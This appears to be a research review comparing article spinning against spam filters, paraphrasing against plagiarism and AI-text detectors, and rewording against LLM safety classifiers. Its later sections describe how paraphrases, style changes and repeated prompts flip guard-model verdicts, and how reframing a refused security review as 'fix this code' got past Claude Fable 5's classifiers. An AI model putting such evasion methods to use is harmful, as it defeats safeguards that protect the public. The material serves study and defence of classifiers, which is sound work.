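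Unrelated articles scored 20% on shingles, which is strange because articles on different subjects rarely share a run of four words. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this. They may have counted each of the five control articles against itself, since five perfect matches among 25 comparisons would give exactly 20%. If they did the same with the spun versions, those scores are also too high, and shingles did even worse than the table shows. The unchanged words would still separate spun articles from unrelated ones.

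In a larger test, DSpin matched all 600 spun versions of 30 articles to their sources. Each article had 20 versions, with one word in three replaced. In both tests DSpin had the same dictionary as the spinner, so the results show how well it works when the defender has the attacker's current tool.

### Spun articles on abused wikis

To find real spam, Zhang and colleagues paid a spammer for a job that promised over 15,000 "legitimate" links. The spammer sent back a list of the pages where the links had been posted, which led the researchers to 797 wikis that anyone could edit and that many other spammers were evidently using too. They collected new pages from these wikis throughout December 2012.

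After removing blank, very short, link-heavy and non-English pages, the researchers had 632,966 left. Of these, 205,085 were surplus exact copies, and DSpin identified 225,070 as spun. The spun pages made up 36% of all 632,966 pages and 52% of the 427,881 that remained without the surplus copies. Neither percentage measures how common spinning was on the web, since the researchers had picked these wikis because spammers used them. On GoArticles, a large article directory that forbade spun content, DSpin classed about 7% of the pages as spun after exact copies were removed.

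DSpin's clusters also give some idea of how the spammers worked. Over 80% of the campaigns on the wikis had nine pages or fewer, but one had 716 pages on 228 sites. Nearly three quarters of the campaigns lasted less than a day. Some clusters contained pages from both the wikis and GoArticles. In most of these, the GoArticles page was weeks or months older, which suggests that spammers had taken it as the article to spin.

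Nearly half of the spam on the wikis consisted of exact copies, which the simplest duplicate filter would have caught. Ardi and Heidemann (2019), in *Precise Detection of Content Reuse in the Web*, likewise concluded that spammers "usually do not bother to obfuscate their copying". They broke 2.86 billion files from a public crawl of 2009–10 into paragraph-sized pieces and looked for identical ones. Most of the Wikipedia copies they found (86%) carried advertising or belonged to link farms. But their method found only identical pieces, so it can't show how many spammers reworded their copies. The DSpin counts are better evidence of rewording, and about half of the spam on those wikis was spun.

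Ardi and Heidemann accepted that they would miss altered copies because they wanted almost no false alarms. With billions of pages, even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than people can review. To check DSpin, Zhang and colleagues inspected two pages from each of 198 clusters, 99 from the wikis and 99 from GoArticles, and found no unrelated pairs. No errors in 198 pairs is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Some of the pairs were mostly duplicates with a different title or footer, so they were not really spun. They did not estimate how many spun pages DSpin missed.

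The study also doesn't show that spinning worked. It counts the pages that spammers posted, and a spammer who sells links by the thousand gets paid whether or not the links raise anyone's rank. Google's Panda update had already demoted spun sites, according to Plagiarism Today, and did so without a spinning dictionary. Google's policy on scaled content abuse, which Search Engine Roundtable (2024) quotes, also mentions "synonymizing." Still, spammers were filling the wikis with spun articles almost two years after Panda, so they or their customers must have thought it worthwhile.

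### When the spinner changes

DSpin depended on access to the attacker's tool, which was possible because The Best Spinner put a copy of its dictionary on every customer's computer. The makers updated the dictionary weekly, according to *DSPIN*, the slides for Zhang and colleagues' conference talk, but 94% of its words were the same when the researchers downloaded it again 138 days later. At that pace, about 85% would remain after a year, so even an old copy would have been useful.

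Zhang and colleagues thought DSpin would also catch articles from other spinners, because they had found plenty of spun pages on the wikis without knowing which tools the spammers had used. Any spinner that uses a dictionary has to leave some words unchanged, and all of them probably leave names and numbers alone. But The Best Spinner was apparently the most popular tool at the time and may have produced most of the spun pages they found. They did not test DSpin on any other spinner.

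Zhang and colleagues expected spammers to respond if search engines adopted the method, and considered how they might do so. A spinner's makers could change the dictionary more often, and the defender would have to obtain each new version. The makers would probably have to use fewer words at any one time, which would make the text worse, though still good enough for link spam. They could also keep the dictionary on their own server and do the spinning there. This would cost them more, but the researchers didn't think it would make spinning unprofitable. In that case, the defender could submit articles to the service and see which words always came back unchanged.

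That last countermeasure should work against any spinner that is for sale, because its makers can't easily tell a researcher from a spammer. It wouldn't work against a tool that a spammer keeps private. Spammers could also pay people to reword the articles. Zhang and colleagues suspected that human writers would leave some words unchanged too, but hadn't tested this.

Shahid, Farooqi and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate Detection of Automatically Spun Content via Stylometric Analysis*, tried to do without the dictionary, DSpin's most awkward requirement. Stylometry measures writing habits, such as how often a text uses words like "the" and how varied its vocabulary is. Researchers mostly use it to identify authors, but Shahid and colleagues reasoned that a spinner disturbs these habits in ways a classifier can learn. Their method could accurately tell whether an article was spun, and could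 also find the source article. But their test articles all came from one popular spinner, so the method may have learned patterns specific to that program rather than to spinning in general.

Two members of the team later found evidence for this worry. In *A Girl Has A Name*, Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020) tested detectors on three authorship obfuscators, programs that reword a text to disguise its author's style. One simplifies the text and swaps in synonyms, another pushes features such as sentence length towards the average, and the third, Mutant-X, searches for the word changes that best mislead an authorship classifier. A style-based method similar to Shahid and colleagues' had an F1 score of only 0.49 to 0.71, depending on the texts. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

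Mahmood and colleagues did better with detectors that used two early language models, BERT and GPT-2, to estimate how predictable each word was from the words around it. A clumsy synonym is usually a less likely word, so reworded text has fewer highly predictable words than the original. The best detectors scored between 0.77 and 0.95. They scored higher on documents that successfully hid their author, perhaps because a stronger disguise damages the text more.

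Those scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 160 designs and reported the best one for each collection of texts, which was a different design each time. Half of the designs averaged 0.72 or less. Results also depended heavily on the obfuscation tool. In one comparison, the average detection error was 0.07 for the obfuscator that simplifies text and 0.72 for Mutant-X.

DSpin, the style-based methods and the predictability detectors all look for traces of a rewriting tool. DSpin looks for words missing from one dictionary, and the others look for disturbances in style or word choice. Such a detector can be very accurate on the tool its designers studied, but it works only until the tool changes. Predictability is probably the most general clue, since any crude substitution makes text less natural, but a rewriter that chooses natural words would remove it.

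Language models can now spin articles. The result in the title of *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) is a problem for style-based detection, because spinning is a kind of editing. A spinner starts from a person's text and keeps much of it, so any traces it leaves are mixed with the original author's style.

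## Paraphrasing against plagiarism and AI-text detectors

Students and researchers can hide copied text with the same spinning software that spammers use. A teacher or editor who suspects this may want to know whether the author copied the text, whether a machine reworded it, and whether the author broke a rule. Detection software can provide evidence of copying or rewording. People often treat its score as showing that the author broke a rule, but the score can't establish that because rules differ between universities and journals.

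### Spun text and text-matching software

Universities mostly look for copying with text-matching software, which searches a large collection of documents for passages that also appear in a student's work. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) tested two such programs on documents assembled from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, research preprints and student theses, and on versions of them reworded by two spinners, SpinBot and SpinnerChief. Turnitin, the market leader, matched 98.7% of the text copied from Wikipedia but only 30.2% after SpinBot had reworded it. PlagScan's match rate fell from 65.0% to 0.5%.

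A 30% match would still make most teachers look more closely. But if a student had spun only a few paragraphs of a longer essay, the match could easily fall below the level that triggers a warning. Turnitin also matched only 5.4% of the text copied unaltered from theses, evidently because its collection contained few of them.

The researchers then trained classifiers to recognise spun text without looking for a source. The best was Longformer, a small language model trained on about 200,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, half of which SpinBot had reworded. Its F1 score was 99.7% on new text from SpinBot and 71.6% on text from SpinnerChief, which was not in its training data. Human readers averaged 78.4% on SpinBot text and 65.6% on SpinnerChief text. Much of what the classifier had learned was specific to one tool, as with earlier style-based detectors.

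SpinnerChief replaced 12.6% of the words at its default setting and 19.4% at a heavier one. The heavier setting cut Turnitin's match on Wikipedia text from 74.5% to 50.1%, but it raised the classifiers' average F1 score by about 5.6 points. That may be partly because the heavier setting is more like SpinBot. Still, it suggests that when a plagiarist uses a crude tool, each extra synonym that hides the source also makes the rewording easier to detect.

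### Tortured phrases

Some of these synonyms are so odd that people can search for them. *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (Cabanac, 2022) explains how these "tortured phrases" get into journals. Fraudsters copy passages from several papers, replace words using a thesaurus, and paste the result into their own article. The machine-learning methods "random forests" and "naïve Bayes" become "irregular timberlands" and "innocent Bayes". The fraudsters don't notice these phrases or don't bother to correct them. Many of the articles probably come from paper mills, companies that write fake papers and sell authorship.

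Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, runs a public website called the Problematic Paper Screener that looks for such papers. It began with a search for 30 phrases in May 2021, which he and two colleagues reported in *Tortured phrases*. The site searches the full text of published articles for every phrase on its list. It covers 130 million papers each week, according to The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025). According to the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, the site lists only papers with at least five tortured phrases or one obvious one, which are 3% of the papers with any match. Volunteers then read the listed papers and report problems on PubPeer, a site for comments on published research.

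The screener had flagged 1,823 papers for tortured phrases by October 2021 and 11,945 two years later. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (Clausse, Badalova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the total had reached 18,582 by early 2025, and that publishers had retracted about 2,900 of those papers, or one in six. These counts don't measure how fast the fraud grew, because the list of phrases was growing too, and each new phrase can turn up old papers. The list had 6,545 phrases by early 2025, and *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues) gives a later figure of more than 7,000.

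Publishers are still retracting papers that contain tortured phrases. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (October 2026) reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers, including one that used "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes" for "smart grids" and "smart homes". Tortured phrases are one sign of the larger paper-mill trade. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 246 papers retracted for reasons connected with paper mills in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023.

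People have to check the matches because an odd phrase can be innocent. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about polluted research on data visualisation, predicts that the screener will flag it for the many tortured phrases it quotes and that a human will then clear it. Vocabulary also varies between fields. Clausse and colleagues at first took "internal war" for a tortured version of "civil war", but social scientists use both.

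They also searched for names that don't match their abbreviations, such as "World Exchange Association (WTO)". This produced 9,322 suspicious cases in a repository of social science documents. By the time they published, they had checked 5,048 cases and found five problematic documents. Most of the others had harmless explanations, such as an English translation of a French institute's name followed by its French initials.

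In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) tried to find new tortured phrases automatically. They hid each word in a sentence, had a language model trained on scientific papers predict it, and flagged the surrounding phrase if the model gave the real word a low probability. The method found 87% of the tortured phrases, but only 61% of the phrases it flagged were tortured. For example, it flagged "brain tumor" and missed "convoluted neural system". Experts therefore still decide which phrases go on the list.

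Many publishers now use the list to screen papers, and the Problematic Paper Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* names Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley among them. The list is public, so paper mills could check their own articles against it. Evidently many didn't, since 1,278 of the flagged papers that Martel and colleagues counted were published in 2023, two years after the screener started.

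A tortured phrase, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer", is good evidence that software reworded the text. It suggests copying but doesn't reveal the source. An editor hardly needs the source in these cases, because an author who submits a medical paper about "bosom peril" either hasn't read it or doesn't mind that it makes no sense.

### Paraphrases from language models

A spinner mostly swaps words and keeps the sentence structure, but a language model can rewrite the whole sentence. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". These mean the same but have no words in common, so comparing shingles could not match them.

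In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) tested how well people could spot machine-paraphrased text. Fifty people read paragraphs one at a time and judged whether each was original or machine-paraphrased. They were right 82% of the time for text from SpinnerChief, 67% for BERT, which still replaced individual words, and 53% for GPT-3, a much larger language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Guessing would have given 50%.

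Readers in the earlier study had found SpinnerChief's text harder to spot, averaging 65.6%. That study used 32 volunteers and ten excerpts, and the later one left out "I don't know" answers, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often people catch spun text. The fall from 82% to 53% is more reliable because it comes from one experiment in which readers judged every tool in the same way.

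Readers also rated the quality of the texts on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-3's paraphrases scored 3.92 for clarity, almost level with the originals' 3.98, while SpinnerChief scored 2.52. For fluency GPT-3 scored 3.60, well below the originals' 4.21. (The paper's abstract has GPT-3 equalling the originals on every measure, but the scores it quotes are the ones that the results table gives for the originals.)

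Most of the software did no better than people on GPT-3's paraphrases, and PlagScan performed at chance. The best detector was GPT-3 itself, given a few examples. It did somewhat better than people, with an F1 score of 64–67%, but it had scored 80–83% on text from SpinnerChief. None of the detectors had trained on GPT-3's paraphrases, so one that had might have done better. But the clumsy wording that had exposed spun text was disappearing.

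### Humanizers against commercial detectors

Once language models could write a passable essay, students no longer needed to copy from sources that text-matching software could find. Universities turned to AI-text detectors, and some companies now sell "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, against a humanizer called Undetectable AI. It used 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013–15, before language models could have written them, and the rest from 2023–25.

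Google's Gemini 3 Flash then produced three new versions of each abstract. For the first, it polished the wording. For the second, it did the same but could also see the full article. For the third, it wrote a new abstract from the article alone. The researchers scored every version with both detectors, humanized it, and scored it again. The table gives the share of texts that each detector flagged, meaning it scored them 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

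| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Polished by AI | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Polished by AI that could see the article | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written by AI from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| All three AI versions after humanizing | 1.5% | 3.4% | 4.0% | 3.9% |

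Pangram caught nearly every abstract that Gemini had written from an article, but both detectors missed at least 96% of the AI versions after a humanizer rewrote them. Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest author who uses AI to edit is now more likely to be punished than a cheat who uses a humanizer.

That conclusion depends on what counts as honest editing. The researchers call the polished abstracts light edits, but they had told Gemini to make at least some changes, to improve the prose and to make it sound more human. Only some journals and universities would allow that. The experiment included no student essays, and it doesn't show how often a detector would flag an essay in which AI had corrected only the grammar.

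The detectors' makers claim that their tools wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human texts. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older abstracts, which supports the claim, though the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The flags on recent originals are harder to interpret because their authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2.1% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues connect such gaps to vocabulary, since texts with more long or academic words tended to score higher. But neither detector flagged any of the 74 older theology abstracts, and theologians presumably used long words in 2013 too, so many of the recent flags are probably correct.

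Adjusting the threshold wouldn't have helped much. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered Pangram's rate for recent originals only from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the rate for polished abstracts stayed around 80–85%.

### Machine wording and broken rules

Pangram was very good at detecting text that a machine had reworded. Given one original and one polished abstract from the older group, it would score the polished one higher 98% of the time. Its score couldn't show whose ideas the abstract contained or whether the journal allowed AI editing.

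Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, built a set of test texts that separates who supplied the content from who worded it. They started with 1,800 human texts, including news articles and stories, and had four small language models write new texts on the same subjects, rewrite the human texts, and rewrite their own. They set each detector to flag 1% of the human originals. Binoculars, the free detector that He and Govindan used to survey websites, caught 93.5% of the texts that models wrote, 83.0% of those texts after the same model rewrote them, and only 15.1% of the human texts that a model rewrote.

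Perrone and Romano treat that last figure as a failure because the detector missed the machine's wording, whereas Karr and colleagues would treat a high figure as a failure because the detector would put human authors at risk. A developer can't satisfy both with a single score. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities look at drafts, revision histories, and the student's explanation of the work and of how they used AI. This evidence is directly relevant to whether the student broke a rule, and a humanizer can't produce most of it.

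Detectors can fail even to recognize machine wording when the text comes from a base model. Developers train a base model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two stages by giving each model the first sentence of 256 human-written passages and scoring its continuations. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, GPTZero's average probability of human authorship was 96.7% for the base version and 30.3% for the assistant. Pangram's averages were 98.8% and 17.1%. The difference was similar for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and also when the opening sentences came from AI.

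Both versions produce machine-written text, so the detectors must be responding largely to habits that models pick up in the second stage of training. The models in this comparison were small, and few students would use a base model directly, because it continues a text instead of following instructions. But the result helps explain how humanizers can work. If detectors recognise an assistant's style, they have less to detect once a rewrite removes it.

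Paraphrasing is a bigger threat to AI-text detectors than to safety classifiers. A student loses nothing by removing the assistant's style, but someone who wants forbidden help from a model has to keep the purpose of the request in some form.

### Humanized text and newer detectors

Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) checked this for 11 commercial humanizers, using rewrites that a public leaderboard collected in October 2026. A program looked for numbers, names and quoted passages in each source text, then tested whether the rewrites kept them. Of the 33 source texts, 20 contained at least one such detail. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35–65% of those 20 texts.

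Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, and many of these did no harm. Nine of the 15 quoted passages weren't anyone's real words, including four that were sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion. The tools altered numbers or names in 11–58% of the texts, and all but one tool did so in at least 20%. The program wrongly flagged some texts and wrongly passed others. One rewrite turned "rest 2–3 days before the event" into "take it easy the day before", and the program passed it because a 2 appeared elsewhere in the text.

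Wrong numbers and misquotations give a careful reader something to check, somewhat as tortured phrases did, but these clues may not last. Wang and colleagues found no reliable link between how well a tool evaded detectors and how many details it altered. They also tested an open humanizer on text from US federal agencies. It kept at least 97% of the numbers and names but reworded most of the quotations.

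Undetectable AI, which got nearly everything past Pangram and GPTZero in Karr and colleagues' test, did worst at evasion of the 11 tools on the leaderboard. Seven commercial detectors gave its output an average 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the best tool's output. The detectors may have become better at recognising its output since the earlier test, or the tool may do better on abstracts than on the leaderboard's essays, emails and marketing copy. Either way, Karr and colleagues' main result, a 96% miss rate, comes from one tool on one kind of text and shouldn't be generalised to all humanizers.

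Detector makers have been training their products on humanized text. DAMAGE, a 2025 detector, came out of a study of 19 humanizers, and two of its three authors also wrote Pangram's technical report. Some newer methods no longer classify text as either human or machine-written. Xu and colleagues cite one from 2025 that estimates how much of a text AI has edited, which would suit a university that allows some AI editing.

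Wang and colleagues instead asked Jev, a general-purpose model that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question, who had produced a text. They tested it on 92 human-written passages from federal agencies, an AI rewrite of each in a deliberately stereotypical AI style, and humanized versions of those rewrites. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, Jev caught 73% of the AI rewrites and 57% of the humanized ones, compared with 5% and 8% for Binoculars.

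That is a large improvement, but the researchers chose the threshold using the same passages they used for testing. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human originals, too many for any university to accept. Binoculars did so badly partly because it relies on how predictable the words are. It tended to rate passages rewritten by 2026 models as more human than the originals.

### Searching the model's own outputs

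*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna et al., 2023) proposes a defence that doesn't depend on style. The company that runs a language model stores every answer the model gives. When a teacher submits a suspicious essay, the company searches the stored answers for one with the same meaning. It can do this with a second model, trained to convert texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, by finding the stored answer whose list is closest to the essay's. If the two are similar enough, the essay probably started as that answer, even if someone has since reworded it.

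In tests with a store of 15 million outputs from one model, retrieval caught 80–97% of paraphrased outputs while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts.

In effect, this turns AI detection back into plagiarism detection, with the model's past answers as the collection to search. Like Turnitin with theses, the search can't find text that isn't in its collection. Perrone and Romano group retrieval with watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text, because both need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. One company's collection doesn't include answers from a competitor's model, so most of the large companies would have to take part. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, and no company has a record of those answers.

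A major provider would have to store far more than 15 million answers, and the more it stored, the more likely a human essay on a common topic would be to resemble one of them. Short texts carry little meaning to match, and an essay that mixes a few AI sentences with the student's own may not resemble any stored answer. Enough rewriting will also change the meaning, though by then the student may have a worse essay. Storing answers also reduces users' privacy, since the company has to keep their conversations and let outsiders search them, even if only indirectly.

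Retrieval hasn't replaced the detectors that universities buy. The 2026 studies by Karr, Xu, Wang, and Perrone and their colleagues tested only detectors that work from the text alone.

A match would show that the model had produced the wording, but not whether the author had asked it to write an abstract or to polish their own. The company could tell which if it also stored the requests. A university would then be reading its students' conversations. A safety classifier doesn't need this search, because the company that runs the model can apply the classifier to the request and the answer as they are written.

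## Whether safety classifiers judge wording or meaning

Spinners and humanizers work against detectors that respond to wording. If safety classifiers respond to meaning instead, the first premise of the comparison with spam, that an attacker can change the wording and keep the purpose, matters much less.

### Label flips

A classifier is invariant under paraphrase if it gives the same verdict to a text and to every faithful rewording of it. For a classifier that scores texts from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and blocks anything below 0.5, this means that a text and all its paraphrases must score on the same side of 0.5. A paraphrase whose score falls on the other side from the original's is a label flip, and the label flip rate is the share of original texts with at least one flip.

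*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example from a guard model, a language model trained and released to serve as a safety classifier. The model scored the answer "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. Both sentences decline a request, but a filter built on this model would block the one that mentions unsafe conversations. If a test had four answers and only this one's label flipped, the label flip rate would be 25%.

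The rate also depends on how many paraphrases the testers try. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, the verdict would flip for 5% of texts tested with one paraphrase and about 40% of texts tested with ten. Testing ten suits a study of attackers, who can also try ten wordings, but flip rates are hard to compare between studies that use different numbers of paraphrases.

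Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models with one to nine billion parameters. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answer them, reword each answer, and check whether each rewording kept the meaning. They sorted the original answers into three bands by score and computed a flip rate for each band.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
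|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can move an answer across the threshold. The confidently unsafe band matters most to an attacker. It contains answers that the guard model scored as clearly unsafe, and for a third to three quarters of them at least one rewording got through.

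Those percentages probably rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many answers fell in each band, but 35.71% matches 5 in 14 and 53.12% matches 17 in 32. The confidently safe band must have been far larger, because a rate of 0.06% takes at least 1,500 answers. So the guard models were quite stable on most of the material, and unstable on a small group of answers they would have blocked.

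### Were the paraphrases faithful?

A flip counts against a classifier only if the meaning stayed the same. To check their judge, Pinneri and Louizos ran it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close equivalents by the human ratings. Keeping only its most confident verdicts raised this to 92%, but the judge then accepted fewer than 7% of the true equivalents. Pinneri and Louizos favour a strict cut-off but don't make clear which one they used for the flip rates. The judge probably did better on Qwen's paraphrases, because they were meant to preserve the meaning, whereas only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent.

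Some of their own examples look doubtful. One guard model scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90. A doorman who admits only people with a pass disobeys the first order but obeys the second, so there is some reason for the scores to differ. In another pair, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" scored 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" scored 0.02. The literal content is similar, but the blunt version is a familiar insult. The wording of hate speech is often part of the harm, so complete invariance to wording may not be desirable there. Invariance is a better standard for instructions on making a weapon, which are about as dangerous in any style.

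The researchers also wrote two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. These avoid the problem of an unreliable judge. The larger Llama Guard gave every refusal an average score above 0.95, but its scores also depended on the preceding prompt. After at least one prompt, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" scored 0.98 lower than the standard refusal. Changing the subject is harmless after any prompt, so this is a clear failure to judge meaning, though evidently a rare one.

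### Training for consistency

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose needs no human labels. The guard model scores all the paraphrases of an answer, a program picks one target score for the whole set, and further training pulls every score towards that target. If $p_i$ is the score of paraphrase $i$ and $\hat p$ is the target, the training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

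The choice of target mattered a great deal. When the target was the average score, flips became rare, but the guard models drifted towards rating everything safe and became less accurate. Consistency alone doesn't show that a guard model works well, because a model that rates everything safe never flips.

The researchers therefore chose the target based on the spread of the scores. If most paraphrases scored low and a few scored much higher, they used the 25th percentile, to keep the target close to the less safe majority. If a few scored much lower than the rest, they used the 75th percentile. If the scores were evenly spread, they used the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious. After this training, accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled answers rose for five of the six models, by between one and just over three percentage points. Both ShieldGemma models became more consistent,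 but their accuracy was still below 50%.

The main result, a 58% cut in flip rates, probably overstates the gain, because it averages the three bands as if they were equally large and because training also moves answers between bands. Such movement can lower a band's flip rate without changing any verdict. For example, rescaling ShieldGemma 9B's scores towards 0.5 cut its flip rate in the ambiguous band from 50% to 3% only by moving stable answers into the band.

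Splitting the answers at 0.5, where the verdict actually changes, gives a fairer comparison.

| Guard model | Judged unsafe: before and after training | Judged safe: before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
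| ShieldGemma, 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |

Among answers judged unsafe, the average flip rate fell from 68% to 45%. Part of that drop may come from the trained models judging more answers unsafe. Among answers judged safe, flips became more common for five of the six models.

The researchers also tested four styles that the training had not covered: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Before training, between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe answers flipped when rewritten in these styles, compared with under 1% for ordinary paraphrases. Training reduced flips among confidently unsafe answers for all six models, so its effect extended beyond the paraphrases used in training. But it increased flips among confidently safe answers for three of the models.

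All of this concerns the wording of answers, which an attacker controls only indirectly, by asking for a particular style. The attacker does write the request, and language models that refuse requests on their own can also be inconsistent in how they respond to its wording. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) describes a set of 10,000 prompts, grouped into clusters of close paraphrases, for measuring how often a model rejects one wording and accepts another in the same cluster. An overall refusal rate hides this inconsistency, because wrongly refused and wrongly accepted prompts can cancel out.

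Paraphrases can also help set a classifier's threshold. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, treats a harmless prompt and its harmless rewordings as interchangeable. If they are, a harmless prompt compared with 19 rewordings has a one in twenty chance of getting the most suspicious score, so flagging only prompts that score higher than all their rewordings would hold false alarms to 5% with any classifier. The guarantee fails if the original differs systematically from its rewordings, for instance because a person wrote the original and a machine wrote the paraphrases.

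Superficial features other than wording can also change a verdict. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that merely repeating a malicious prompt got it past five of nine lightweight guard models, for 8% to 92% of the prompts tested.

Premise 1 therefore holds at least partly for small open guard models. These experiments didn't test larger classifiers trained on a narrow field such as biology, which may be much more consistent. In the most prominent case involving such a classifier, which came from computer security, people disagreed about whether two requests meant the same thing.

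### "Fix this code"

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict cybersecurity classifiers, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Researchers at Amazon gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several more steps, some done by hand.

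This account comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert. Her company, Luta Security, published it as *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had privately shown her the Amazon report and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

The export controls that followed on 12 June 2026 required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could access either model, including its own foreign employees. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls this step unprecedented. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), users had lost Fable 5 by about ten that evening. They got it back on 1 July.

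Anthropic said at the time that the department's letter didn't give details of the security concern. The fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He also said that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

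Other officials gave overlapping reasons. One blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to the company denied that it had refused a fix. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reported concern about Chinese access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised that concern in their talks about the jailbreak. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). None of these accounts includes a published evaluation, and only part of the government's case depends on what the two requests meant.

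### The same request or a different one?

The administration treated "fix this code" as a reworded version of a forbidden request, and there is a good argument for this. A model can't repair a flaw without finding it, so someone who gets the repaired code also gets most of what the refused review would have told them. Kahn (2026) makes this point in *'Fix this code'* and notes that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses. On this reading, the safeguard checked whether a request sounded like security research and missed that a differently worded request needed the same ability.

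Moussouris thinks the requests were not the same. Programmers routinely ask for bug fixes, and they need an explanation of each fix and a test to check that it works. She argues that the prompts succeeded because they were defensive, so this was "not a guardrail bypass". She predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders.

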